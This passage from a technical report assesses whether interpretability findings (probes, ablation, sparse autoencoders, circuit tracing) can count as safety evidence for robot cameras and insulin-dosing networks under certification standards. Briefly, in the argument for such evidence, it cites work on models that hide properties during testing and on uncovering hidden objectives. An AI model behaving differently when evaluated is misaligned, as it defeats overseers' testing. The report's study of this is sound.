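0.4b + v > 0.5.

The engineer doesn't know this. The network spreads both quantities over hundreds of neurons, many of which respond to several things at once.

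The engineer suspects that vests matter and starts with a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from the activations. The engineer records the activations x of one layer for 2,000 pictures, half of them showing a vest, and fits weights w and a constant c so that w·x + c is positive when there is a vest. If the formula also works on new pictures, the layer contains information about vests, though the network might not use it.

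To find out, the engineer removes the information, which researchers call ablation. For a standing worker in a vest, b and v are both 1 and the score is 1.4. With v set to zero, the score falls to 0.4 and the stop command disappears. Activation patching can test the opposite change. The engineer copies v from the picture of the worker into the network while it processes a picture of an empty floor. The score rises from 0 to 1, and the arm stops even though nobody is there. As a control, the engineer makes random changes of the same size, which should have much less effect.

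From these experiments, the developers can predict that the camera will miss a worker without a vest, because the detection score is only 0.4. A colleague can test this by taking off the vest while the laser scanner still guards the arm. If the prediction is right, the developers know which pictures to add to the training set.

A probe finds only what the engineer thought of looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds candidate features without labels, by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

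z = ReLU(TopK(Ex)), x̂ = Dz.

The matrix E gives every feature a score, TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. D then rebuilds the activations from the remaining scores. Training adjusts E and D until the rebuilt activations, x̂, are close to the original activations, x. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to layers with 2,048 values and kept 100 features at a time. Researchers guess a feature's meaning from the inputs that activate it most, and need ablation or patching to test the guess.

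In circuit tracing, the engineer follows a feature through the network, looking for the earlier neurons that produce v and the later ones that carry it to the stop command. The engineer leaves out connections that make no difference, and the remaining part of the network is called a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes tracing circuits through a replacement model, in which more readable components stand in for parts of the original.

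### Saliency maps and readable models

A saliency map colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. For the worker in the vest, it would probably highlight the torso whether the network relies on the body shape or on the vest. The map shows which pixels mattered, but not what the network computed from them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decided against such methods in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* because the results can depend on subjective interpretation.

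Another option is to build a model that people can read. An engineer can run a trained dosing network on millions of simulated glucose histories, record its doses and fit a decision tree to them. One branch might be "if glucose is below 80 mg/dL, give nothing". If the tree replaces the network in the pump, a reviewer can read the program that sets the doses, although the tree may control glucose less well. If the network stays in the pump, the tree only approximates it, and the two may disagree on some of the dangerous histories.

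Barez and colleagues also cover networks that developers make easier to read during training, for example by forcing most of the connection weights to zero. Such a network can be read directly, without a separate approximation.

### A network that plans

Some of the most detailed interpretability work on a system that chooses actions concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the boxes move.

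Researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, whether and from which direction the player would later step onto it, and whether and in which direction a box would leave it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the picture of the board alone, so the network had computed something about its future moves. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets.

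To test whether the network followed these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the activations so that the internal plan avoided the short route. When they did this in the network's last layer, the player took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. For routes where the player pushed a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. In the first layer, the box intervention worked in only 56.2% of attempts.

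Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a similar network by working out part of its algorithm from its weights. The network stores its plan in channels, which are grids with one value for each square. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right. The weights extend each route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

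Taufeeque and colleagues used this account to make a prediction that tests alone would probably not have suggested. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of a plan. Erasing the stored values in those 59 lowered the share of puzzles the network solved by about 58%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by about 10%, so they also contribute. Nobody could work out a meaning for 21 of them.

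### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in such models associated with words like "fast" and "slow", and held groups of them at fixed values. In simulation, holding the "fast" groups fixed produced movements about 28% larger on average than holding the "slow" groups fixed.

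On a real UR5 arm, the "slow" and "low" groups of neurons had the intended effect, while "fast" and "high" made little difference. Each variant had only ten runs. In the speed test, the arm carried out the unmodified commands while the researchers recorded what the altered model would have done, so the test does not show how the arm would behave if it followed the slower commands. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group of neurons can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which would be a problem in a safety function.

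Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used probes to steer a robot while it worked. When a probe's prediction leaves a permitted range, their controller makes the smallest change to the activations that brings it back. Each task ran 50 times with each method:

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified model | Changed instruction | Changed activations |
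|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a coffee mug by the handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

These effects are large, but 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Buurmeijer and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee safety. Their mathematical guarantee covers the probe's prediction, and the robot can still do something else. Clipping the commanded movement, a conventional safeguard, also worked well for limiting how high the arm lifted an object.

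Swann and colleagues studied what the models had learned and found that most features in their sparse autoencoders corresponded to memorised sequences from particular training demonstrations. A smaller number responded to general events, such as grasping, in many different scenes. Training on larger and more varied data produced more of the general features. A factory robot that has memorised demonstrations may fail when somebody moves a bin.

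Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used activation patching to investigate this kind of failure. They recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. For the model π0.5, the resulting commands resembled those of the old task more than those of the new one 99.6% of the time across 1,968 simulated episodes, excluding near-ties. For two other models, the figures were 52% and 57%.

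The researchers repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial arm. The arm carried out the recorded task in all 26 attempts in one direction and in 18 of 26 in the other, compared with 1 of 48 attempts with random changes of the same size. When the researchers moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials, even if a different block or nothing was there.

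Grant and colleagues conclude that the model stores movements tied to fixed coordinates, which would explain why such robots fail when objects move. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because they inserted the recording into the last two layers of the part that produces the movements, which is close to replaying the old commands. Without the insertion, the same arm went to the object in its new position.

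More worryingly for safety, they also found that π0.5, when told not to do a task, did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Yet a probe could tell the types of instruction apart with over 99% accuracy. An engineer relying on the probe alone might have concluded that the robot understood "do not".

*RoboIRS* (October 2026) lists several studies on steering robots and adds another method that alters activations without retraining. All these studies used games or general-purpose research robots. A dosing network such as the University of Virginia's might be easier to study because it copies a known algorithm. An engineer could look inside the network for a quantity that the algorithm calculates, such as the glucose level predicted for half an hour ahead, change it, and check whether the dose changes as it would in the algorithm.

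### How much does an explanation cover?

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network actually computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, describe two common measures. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different output from the whole network:

error = 1 − (number of matching outputs) / (number of inputs).

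The other measure also tests the intermediate steps. The researcher changes a quantity in the explanation, makes the corresponding change inside the network, and measures how often the two give the same output. A score of 1 means they always agree. An explanation can have no circuit error and still score poorly on this measure if it reaches the right answers through different steps from the network's.

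Taufeeque and colleagues measured how often changing the channels they had labelled in the Sokoban network made the player take a different move. They succeeded in 88% of 10,000 cases with the movement channels, and in 99.7% with the channels that hold only the next move. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the next-move channels come just before the output.

Reconstruction accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a sparse autoencoder has kept the information a controller needs. In one test by Grant and colleagues, an autoencoder reproduced more than 95% of the variation in a robot model's activations, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3% when it ran on the reproduced activations. The autoencoder had averaged over the steps of a movement, and the small part it lost included the difference between approaching an object and gripping it.

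Even a very faithful explanation may leave out the cases that matter for safety. Suppose a circuit matches the camera's network on 99.9% of pictures. It then gives a different output on one in 1,000, whereas the camera may miss only one person in 10 million. The misses could all be among the pictures the circuit doesn't explain.

Ablation can also miss a real dependence. When Grant and colleagues removed single features from the robot models, the removal had no effect in 28% to 92% of the concept and task combinations they tested, probably because other features carried the same information. So if the network still commands a stop after the engineer removes the vest feature, it may still depend on vests.

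### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this as "either, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers tried two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network's internal steps perfectly. They also found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of the same circuit.

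One possible reply, discussed in the paper, is that an explanation only has to predict and control behaviour, so it needn't be the only one. That is reasonable for a network with four possible inputs, since anyone can check them all. It is less reassuring for a network that takes camera images. "The network looks for vests" and "the network looks for bright colours at chest height" might fit every test picture equally well but give different predictions for a worker in a yellow raincoat, and the engineer would have to think of testing that case to find out which is right.

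Sparse autoencoders have drawn particular criticism. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automated scores of feature readability did not distinguish trained transformers from ones with random weights. Transformers are the type of network behind language models and most of the robot models above. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a feature's readability alone is weak evidence of what a trained network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

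Sparse autoencoders also did no better than simpler methods in two practical comparisons. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model, testing on kinds of requests that differed from the training data. They did worse than simple probes, and the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods did about as well at identifying misleading correlations, but they did not rule out that the autoencoders are useful for other tasks.

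These results are less damaging for safety controllers than for language models. The maker of a person detector already knows much of what to look for, such as posture, clothing and lighting, and can label pictures to train a probe. Probes take little compute, and Smith and colleagues found that they performed very well. It is harder to find features that nobody suspects, which sparse autoencoders were supposed to do.

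Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still list failure modes of the autoencoder, including features that change with its random starting point. They also warn that, across the whole field, a partial or wrong explanation can create false confidence. They consider it an open problem whether methods developed for transformers carry over to other networks. The Sokoban work is encouraging on that point because its network was not a transformer.

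### Turning an explanation into a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) deals with faithfulness more strictly, by using an explanation of a network to prove a lower limit on its accuracy. The proof also accounts for everything in the network that the explanation leaves out, so a wrong explanation makes the guaranteed accuracy lower or the proof longer but cannot make the guarantee false.

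Their networks had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. Suppose there are four numbers, each from 0 to 63. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ combinations, almost 17 million, and counts the correct answers. If the explanation is that the network gives the most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output, a second proof can compare the weights for each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers and calculate how much the other numbers could disturb the result. This second proof is much shorter, but the accuracy it guarantees may be lower than the true accuracy.

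*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how a more faithful explanation gives a tighter limit with less computation, so researchers can use compact proofs to compare explanations. The limit holds for the whole set of inputs that the proof covers, whereas circuit error is measured on a sample of inputs.

The main obstacle is the part of the network that the explanation doesn't account for. Suppose it consists of 100 small terms, each of which can shift the output by up to 0.01 in either direction. If they vary independently, they will mostly cancel out, usually shifting the output by about 0.1 or less. A proof has to allow for all of them shifting the output in the same direction, by a total of 1. In a network with many layers, these allowances build up until the guaranteed accuracy is too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical case instead, but such an estimate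 would no longer be a proof.

The compact-proof method was tested on single-layer networks that lacked several components of larger models. For a small dosing network, ordinary verification tools are much more developed, and they don't require an explanation of how the network works. For the camera, a compact proof would also need a precise description of the images it will capture and the right answer for each one.

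## Could interpretability findings count towards certification?

None of the laws, standards and guidance documents discussed so far describes a case in which a regulator, notified body or standards committee accepted findings about a network's internal workings as evidence that a machine or medical device is safe. Such a case could exist without appearing in them, because they mostly set out rules rather than report individual decisions. The evidence behind those decisions may also be unpublished, since notified bodies need the manufacturer's agreement to release their evaluation reports and the FDA's public summaries can leave out trade secrets.

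The same documents do not rule out interpretability findings as evidence. The European notified bodies come closest to requesting them when they ask whether a medical device manufacturer has considered synthesising inputs that activate the model very strongly. The sentence closest to a refusal is in TR 5469 and concerns explanations that cover only some of a network's layers.

### Where existing rules leave room

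Clause 8.1.2 of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, allows learned software to be in class I once engineers have analysed and verified its parameters. So interpretability research could in principle move a network from class II to class I. But even the detailed account of the Sokoban network left some channels without a known meaning, and an assessor could hardly call their parameters analysed and verified.

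The clause also lets engineers extract knowledge from a trained model and use it to build a new one. Suppose researchers find that a dosing network holds back insulin whenever glucose has been falling for 40 minutes, even if the current reading is high. An engineer could write this rule in conventional code, check it with doctors and install it in a pump that has no network. The explanation of the network would not have to be correct, because the rule is what the pump runs and the assessor examines. However, the pump would lose anything the network had learned that nobody extracted.

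For networks that remain in class II, clause 8.3 describes a methodical, formally documented evaluation of the model's interpretability, in proportion to the risk. The evaluation considers whether enough information about the system is available, and whether that information is understandable to its intended readers, consistently correct, complete, reproducible, and adequate for the confidence required. The clause warns that a system's account of its decisions can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete. A manufacturer that shows an assessor a convincing diagram of the camera's "person circuit" has therefore shown only that the explanation can be understood.

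Clause 9.6 of TR 5469 covers explainable AI. If developers could explain a network well enough, they could assure its safety much as they do for conventional software. TR 5469 says that requiring this of every class II system is impractical at present, but that partial methods, such as heat maps of the internal nodes behind a decision, may help with verification and audits. It also says that understanding the middle layers of a deep network is "not alone sufficient" to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation. For example, the camera's middle layers might represent a crouching worker perfectly while a later layer doesn't use that information.

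The Machinery Regulation is even more open. Annex IV in the European Union's consolidated text requires the technical documentation to include the results of the "design calculations, tests, inspections and examinations" the manufacturer carried out to verify conformity. The Regulation does not define these terms, so a report on ablation experiments could count as an examination. A separate point covers research and tests on components.

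If no harmonised standard applies, the manufacturer must also describe the other technical specifications it followed. A laboratory protocol for ablation would not qualify by itself, because the Regulation defines a technical specification as a document that prescribes requirements for products. The manufacturer would have to turn the protocol into a requirement, such as "removing information about clothing colour must not cancel more than one stop in 10,000". A notified body would then have to decide whether meeting that requirement improves safety.

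### Qualifying the tools

Engineers also have to justify relying on an interpretability tool. IEC 61508-3 sorts development tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that can end up in the running program. T2 tools help engineers test or verify the program, so an error in one can hide a defect but cannot create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce part of the program itself.

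Software that only examines a frozen network would be a T2 tool, but it would become a T3 tool if engineers used it to edit the network's weights before sale. For a T2 tool, engineers need documentation of what it does and how to use it. They must also assess how much they rely on it and guard against tool failures that could affect the program. Only T3 tools need evidence that they conform to their specification.

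These modest demands concern the tool's software more than the scientific method behind it. A sparse autoencoder can run exactly as documented and still miss the feature that matters. The four attributes that TR 5469 lists for simulation tools are a better model. Assessors ask whether the tool suits its purpose, whether its algorithms are sound, how accurately its results match the real world, and how well it reveals faults, which nobody can yet say for interpretability tools.

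Through its voluntary Medical Device Development Tools programme, the FDA qualifies tools that many manufacturers could share. It qualifies each tool for a stated context of use, and device makers can then use the tool in that context without proving its suitability again. The programme covers biomarker tests, ways of measuring patients' outcomes, and non-clinical models that measure or predict how a device performs.

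A method for finding hidden dependencies in dosing networks might fit the non-clinical category. Its context of use would probably be narrow, for example detecting whether a frozen network of a certain type and size uses the time of day to set doses. The applicant would need evidence that the method detects this reliably, and that evidence is again missing.

### How aviation asks for explanations

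Aviation guidance goes further than the machinery and device rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s 2024 *Concept Paper* on AI that assists people or cooperates with them sets out explainability objectives. Applicants list the groups other than end users who need to understand the system, such as engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, and describe what each group needs. The explanations should at least help strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, detect remaining bias and support the "absence of unintended behaviours". Applicants then choose and document methods that meet these needs.

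The last goal is very demanding, because finding some unintended behaviours does not show that there are no others. EASA sets no threshold for meeting it. For image networks, the agency mentions methods such as filter visualisations, saliency maps and inputs that strongly activate the network, but it calls this material illustrative and expects it to change as research progresses. It also regards explanation as impractical without prior confidence in the training data, the training process and the tests, so an explanation can add to that evidence but cannot replace it.

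Other objectives require less knowledge of the network. The system should indicate the level of confidence in its output, monitor whether inputs and outputs stay within their specified limits, and record enough data so that its behaviour can be explained after an accident. An applicant that moves an approved model to another airport has to address these objectives again and revisit its choice of explanation methods.

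EASA is still developing this guidance. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, and it planned a second proposal for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The first proposal responds to the AI Act, and EASA wants to extend the framework to other areas of aviation later. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August on a new issue of the concept paper, which adds more advanced automation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

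A research group at Stanford has tried to produce the kind of evidence it believes EASA wants. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find four key points of a runway in pictures taken during a landing approach. They then split its internal activations into 512 features, using pictures from four sources with different visual styles. They called a feature "contentful" if it appeared about equally often in all four, meaning it probably represented something like runway markings. If it appeared mainly in one or two, they took it to represent style, such as a simulator's textures. They found that 82% of the network's reliance was on contentful features.

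That figure offers limited reassurance because the researchers drew the line between content and style at the median, so about half of the features will always count as contentful, however badly a network has learned. A second network, trained from scratch, scored 80% even though its median error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score cannot explain this difference in performance. They also calculated reliance from weights and activations, and did not test whether changing the features changed the predictions.

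The paper's second result is a monitor that rejects a picture if too few relevant features are active. Using only 34 features, it scored a picture with the runway in view above one without it in about 96% of random pairs. This monitor would not work unchanged for the robot's camera. A runway should always be in view during a landing approach, so missing runway features are a warning, whereas the zone on the factory floor is usually empty, so missing person features are normal. The camera's monitor would instead have to stop the arm unless it recognised every part of the picture as familiar floor or equipment.

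The study is a research proposal, and no authority has accepted its method. Valentin and colleagues say that EASA's guidance requires evidence about a network's "situation representation", but they cite objectives from the chapter on human factors, which concerns what a system's users need. EASA might accept much less than a study of the network's features.

### The argument for accepting such evidence

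The case for interpretability starts from the limits of testing. A test covers only a sample of the situations the camera will encounter. Valentin and colleagues point out that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, recognises that testing alone cannot show the absence of errors.

The next premise is that a network's internal mechanisms determine what it does in untested situations. If everyone in the test pictures wears a vest, a detector that responds to vests gets the same test results as one that responds to bodies, but only the second will stop the robot arm for a visitor in a grey coat.

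Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a similar argument about general AI systems in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that a model that hides a property during testing produces the same test record as a model that never had it, so they want evaluators to be able to use probes, activation patching and comparisons of a model before and after training.

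This argument is weaker for machinery. A person detector does not deliberately behave well for an assessor, although a gap in the test set can have the same effect. Seth and Sankarapu themselves consider tests sufficient for narrower properties, such as limits on how much a disturbance can affect a model, and much of what a machinery assessor asks about is of this kind. But someone has to think of a property before it can be tested, and nobody may have thought to test the effect of vests.

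The final premise is that inspection can reveal the mechanisms. The Sokoban research supports this, because the researchers' account of the network led to a successful prediction about much larger puzzles. The evidence from robot models is patchier.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that inspection can add something, not that it adds enough to justify the effort. Barez and colleagues write that the link between understanding a network's mechanisms and making it safer is largely untested, and ask whether other methods could improve safety equally well. An engineer who already suspects that a network relies on vests to detect people can test it on photographs of people without vests, and doesn't need probes. Inspection is more valuable when it suggests a test nobody had considered, or when the test would be dangerous, such as giving a pump wearer repeated doses during a serious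 illness.

### The argument against accepting it

The main objections are that an explanation may misrepresent how the network works, that it is almost always incomplete, and that nobody knows how often the methods go wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that relying on a single unstable result can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. An engineer who finds one circuit in the camera's network might find a different one with slightly different pictures, which would change the explanation in the safety case even though the network had stayed the same.

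Incompleteness is harder to fix with better statistics, because the dangerous cases may be among the few that an explanation leaves out. TR 5469 warns about unexplained layers for a similar reason.

It is hard to decide how much weight an interpretability finding deserves without knowing how often the method is wrong. A scanner's maker can state how often the scanner fails, and a test of the camera gives a confidence interval for its miss rate. No comparable figure exists for a probe or a sparse autoencoder used to look for dangerous dependencies. Barez and colleagues report that interpretability methods use incompatible measures and that the field has no standard evaluation. They count evaluation methods and safety benchmarks among the field's most pressing open problems.

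Safety engineers already accept evidence without a known error rate, so the lack of one is not a reason to reject interpretability on principle. Nobody knows what share of dangerous faults a code review misses, and only convention links the techniques in IEC 61508 to its failure rates. However, assessors have decades of experience with code reviews, and two competent reviewers will normally agree on what a line of code does. By contrast, researchers have found several valid explanations for a single network with only two inputs.

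Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They acknowledge that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap that behavioural tests leave.

### Finding a fault and finding nothing

Evidence of a fault is much easier to use than evidence that there is none. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the camera's network relies on vests. Suppose also that an inspection method detects this reliance in 80% of the networks that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

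If the method indicates reliance on vests, the probability of this fault rises from 30% to about 87%. The engineer does not have to trust this number, because a test without the vest can confirm the fault regardless of what led the engineer to suspect it.

If the method finds nothing, the probability falls to about 8%, which is useful but depends on the 80% detection rate. If the method finds only 20% of such faults, the probability falls only to about 27%, and the inspection has achieved very little. The engineer cannot tell from the clean result which detection rate is right. Even strong evidence about vests would leave other shortcuts open, such as relying on shadows, hard hats or the way people walk.

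Safety cases can use this asymmetry. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a form of safety case called Assurance 2.0, in which developers must write down "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and either resolve each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. For example, "the network relies on vests" is a defeater for the claim that the camera recognises people in any clothing. Interpretability can help engineers find defeaters and can supply some of the evidence for resolving them, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

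### The debate in medicine

People have argued for years about whether medical AI systems need to be explainable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) pointed out that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and how lithium affects mood is still uncertain. London argued that careful evidence of a system's accuracy and reliability matters more than an account of its reasoning.

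The FDA's rules for automated insulin controllers are broadly compatible with this view, since they require clinical data and verified safeguards but no explanation of how the algorithm chooses a dose. But the comparison with drugs is limited, because a drug's effect usually changes gradually with the dose, whereas a neural network may respond very differently to two similar glucose records. A trial with a few hundred people may therefore reveal less about a network than about a drug. A retrained network is also more like a new drug than a new batch of the old one.

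In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) reached a conclusion similar to London's with a different argument. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows only which areas influenced the model's output, so the doctor has to infer why they mattered and may assume that the model used the same features a doctor would. They recommended thorough validation and cautioned against requiring explanations for clinical use. They mainly criticized explanations of individual decisions, and saw more value in explanations that help developers and auditors examine a system as a whole.

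Cynthia Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019) proposed avoiding the problem by using models that people can read. An explanation that differs from the model must be wrong for some inputs, and one that never differed could replace the model. Rudin argued that readable models often perform just as well when the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure.

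This is a serious challenge to learned insulin dosing. The University of Virginia's network copies a controller that engineers can already read, and its main advantage over that controller is needing less computing power. Rudin's proposal helps much less with the robot's camera, because individual pixels have no such meaning and nobody has written a short, readable program that recognises people as well as a neural network does.

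Later papers disagreed. Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues (2021) argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that explanations produced after the fact may not be the real reasons for a prediction, and that regulators should focus on evidence of safety and effectiveness. Chang Ho Yoon, Robert Torrance and Naomi Scheinerman (2022) defended interpretability in *Machine learning in medicine*, arguing that software which decides in place of a doctor raises liability questions that drugs do not, and that explainable algorithms make bias easier to find and reduce.

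Much of this debate concerns explanations for doctors and patients. An on-screen explanation would not protect someone who is asleep when their insulin pump chooses a dose. An engineer who inspects the network before sale is instead looking for faults, and can judge an interpretability finding by whether it leads to a fault that tests confirm.

### Six possible roles

Interpretability findings could have several roles in certification, each needing a different standard of proof. The table lists these roles from least to most demanding.

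| Role | Example | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding hazards | A probe suggests that the camera uses vests, so the team adds workers without vests to the hazard analysis | A test to confirm each suspected fault |
| Choosing tests | A dosing network seems to use the time of day, so the team recruits shift workers for the trial | Other tests chosen without the tool |
| Investigating incidents | After an overdose, engineers look for the input that raised the dose | Recorded inputs, the exact model version and a replay that reproduces the dose |
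| Designing monitors | The arm stops when the network does not recognise part of the floor | Measured rates of missed dangers and false alarms |
| Supporting a claim | Ablation results back up the camera's tests on different clothing | Blind trials, a known miss rate and agreement between independent teams |
| Carrying a claim alone | An account of the network replaces tests of person detection | A faithful explanation that covers the whole network and every relevant input |

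Manufacturers can already use interpretability to find hazards and choose tests without anyone's permission. A false lead wastes some testing time but does not make the arm more dangerous. However, manufacturers may come to rely on the tool and stop looking for hazards in other ways. If they use it to choose every test, the tests will also miss any hazard it does not reveal.

TR 5469 notes that explainable AI can help after an incident if somebody has recorded the input data and can reproduce them. If a controller gave a dangerous dose, for example, an investigator could then change one input or internal feature at a time and see whether the controller still gives it. This may show what produced the dose in that case, but it does not show how many other such cases exist.

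If the arm relies on a monitor of the controller's internal features to make it stop, the monitor's maker needs a failure rate for the monitor. An appealing explanation of the features can't replace that figure. The requirement is less strict if the monitor only adds stops to those the scanner triggers.

To support a claim, an interpretability method needs a record of finding faults that the investigators did not already know about. One team could train 60 person detectors and plant a fault in 30 of them, such as reliance on vests, shadows or floor markings. A second team would then examine all 60 without knowing which were faulty. If the second team found all 30 faults, the method's true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, with 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 1%, the team would have to find about 300 planted faults without missing any. Planted faults may also be easier to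 find than those that arise by accident.

Such a trial should include a third team that can run the detectors but not look inside them, to show whether the inspection added anything. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools were much better at uncovering hidden objectives than a team without access to the data. That difference in access means the result does not isolate the value of the tools. The successful teams also had access that independent evaluators usually lack under current rules. To repeat a manufacturer's findings, a notified body would need the network's weights and suitable images.

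The overlap between two teams' findings can help estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 faults in a network, another finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. If the teams work independently and all faults are equally easy to find, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together the teams have found 14, so about one remains. If only 3 faults are the same, the estimated total is 40, and the teams have found 19. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to find, which is likely when both teams use the same kind of tool.

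No current interpretability method is close to supporting a safety claim alone. Barez and colleagues recommend treating interpretability as one of several layers of defence, not as a guarantee of safety by itself. To replace all other evidence, an explanation would have to account for the whole network on every relevant input, which would make it very similar to a mathematical proof.
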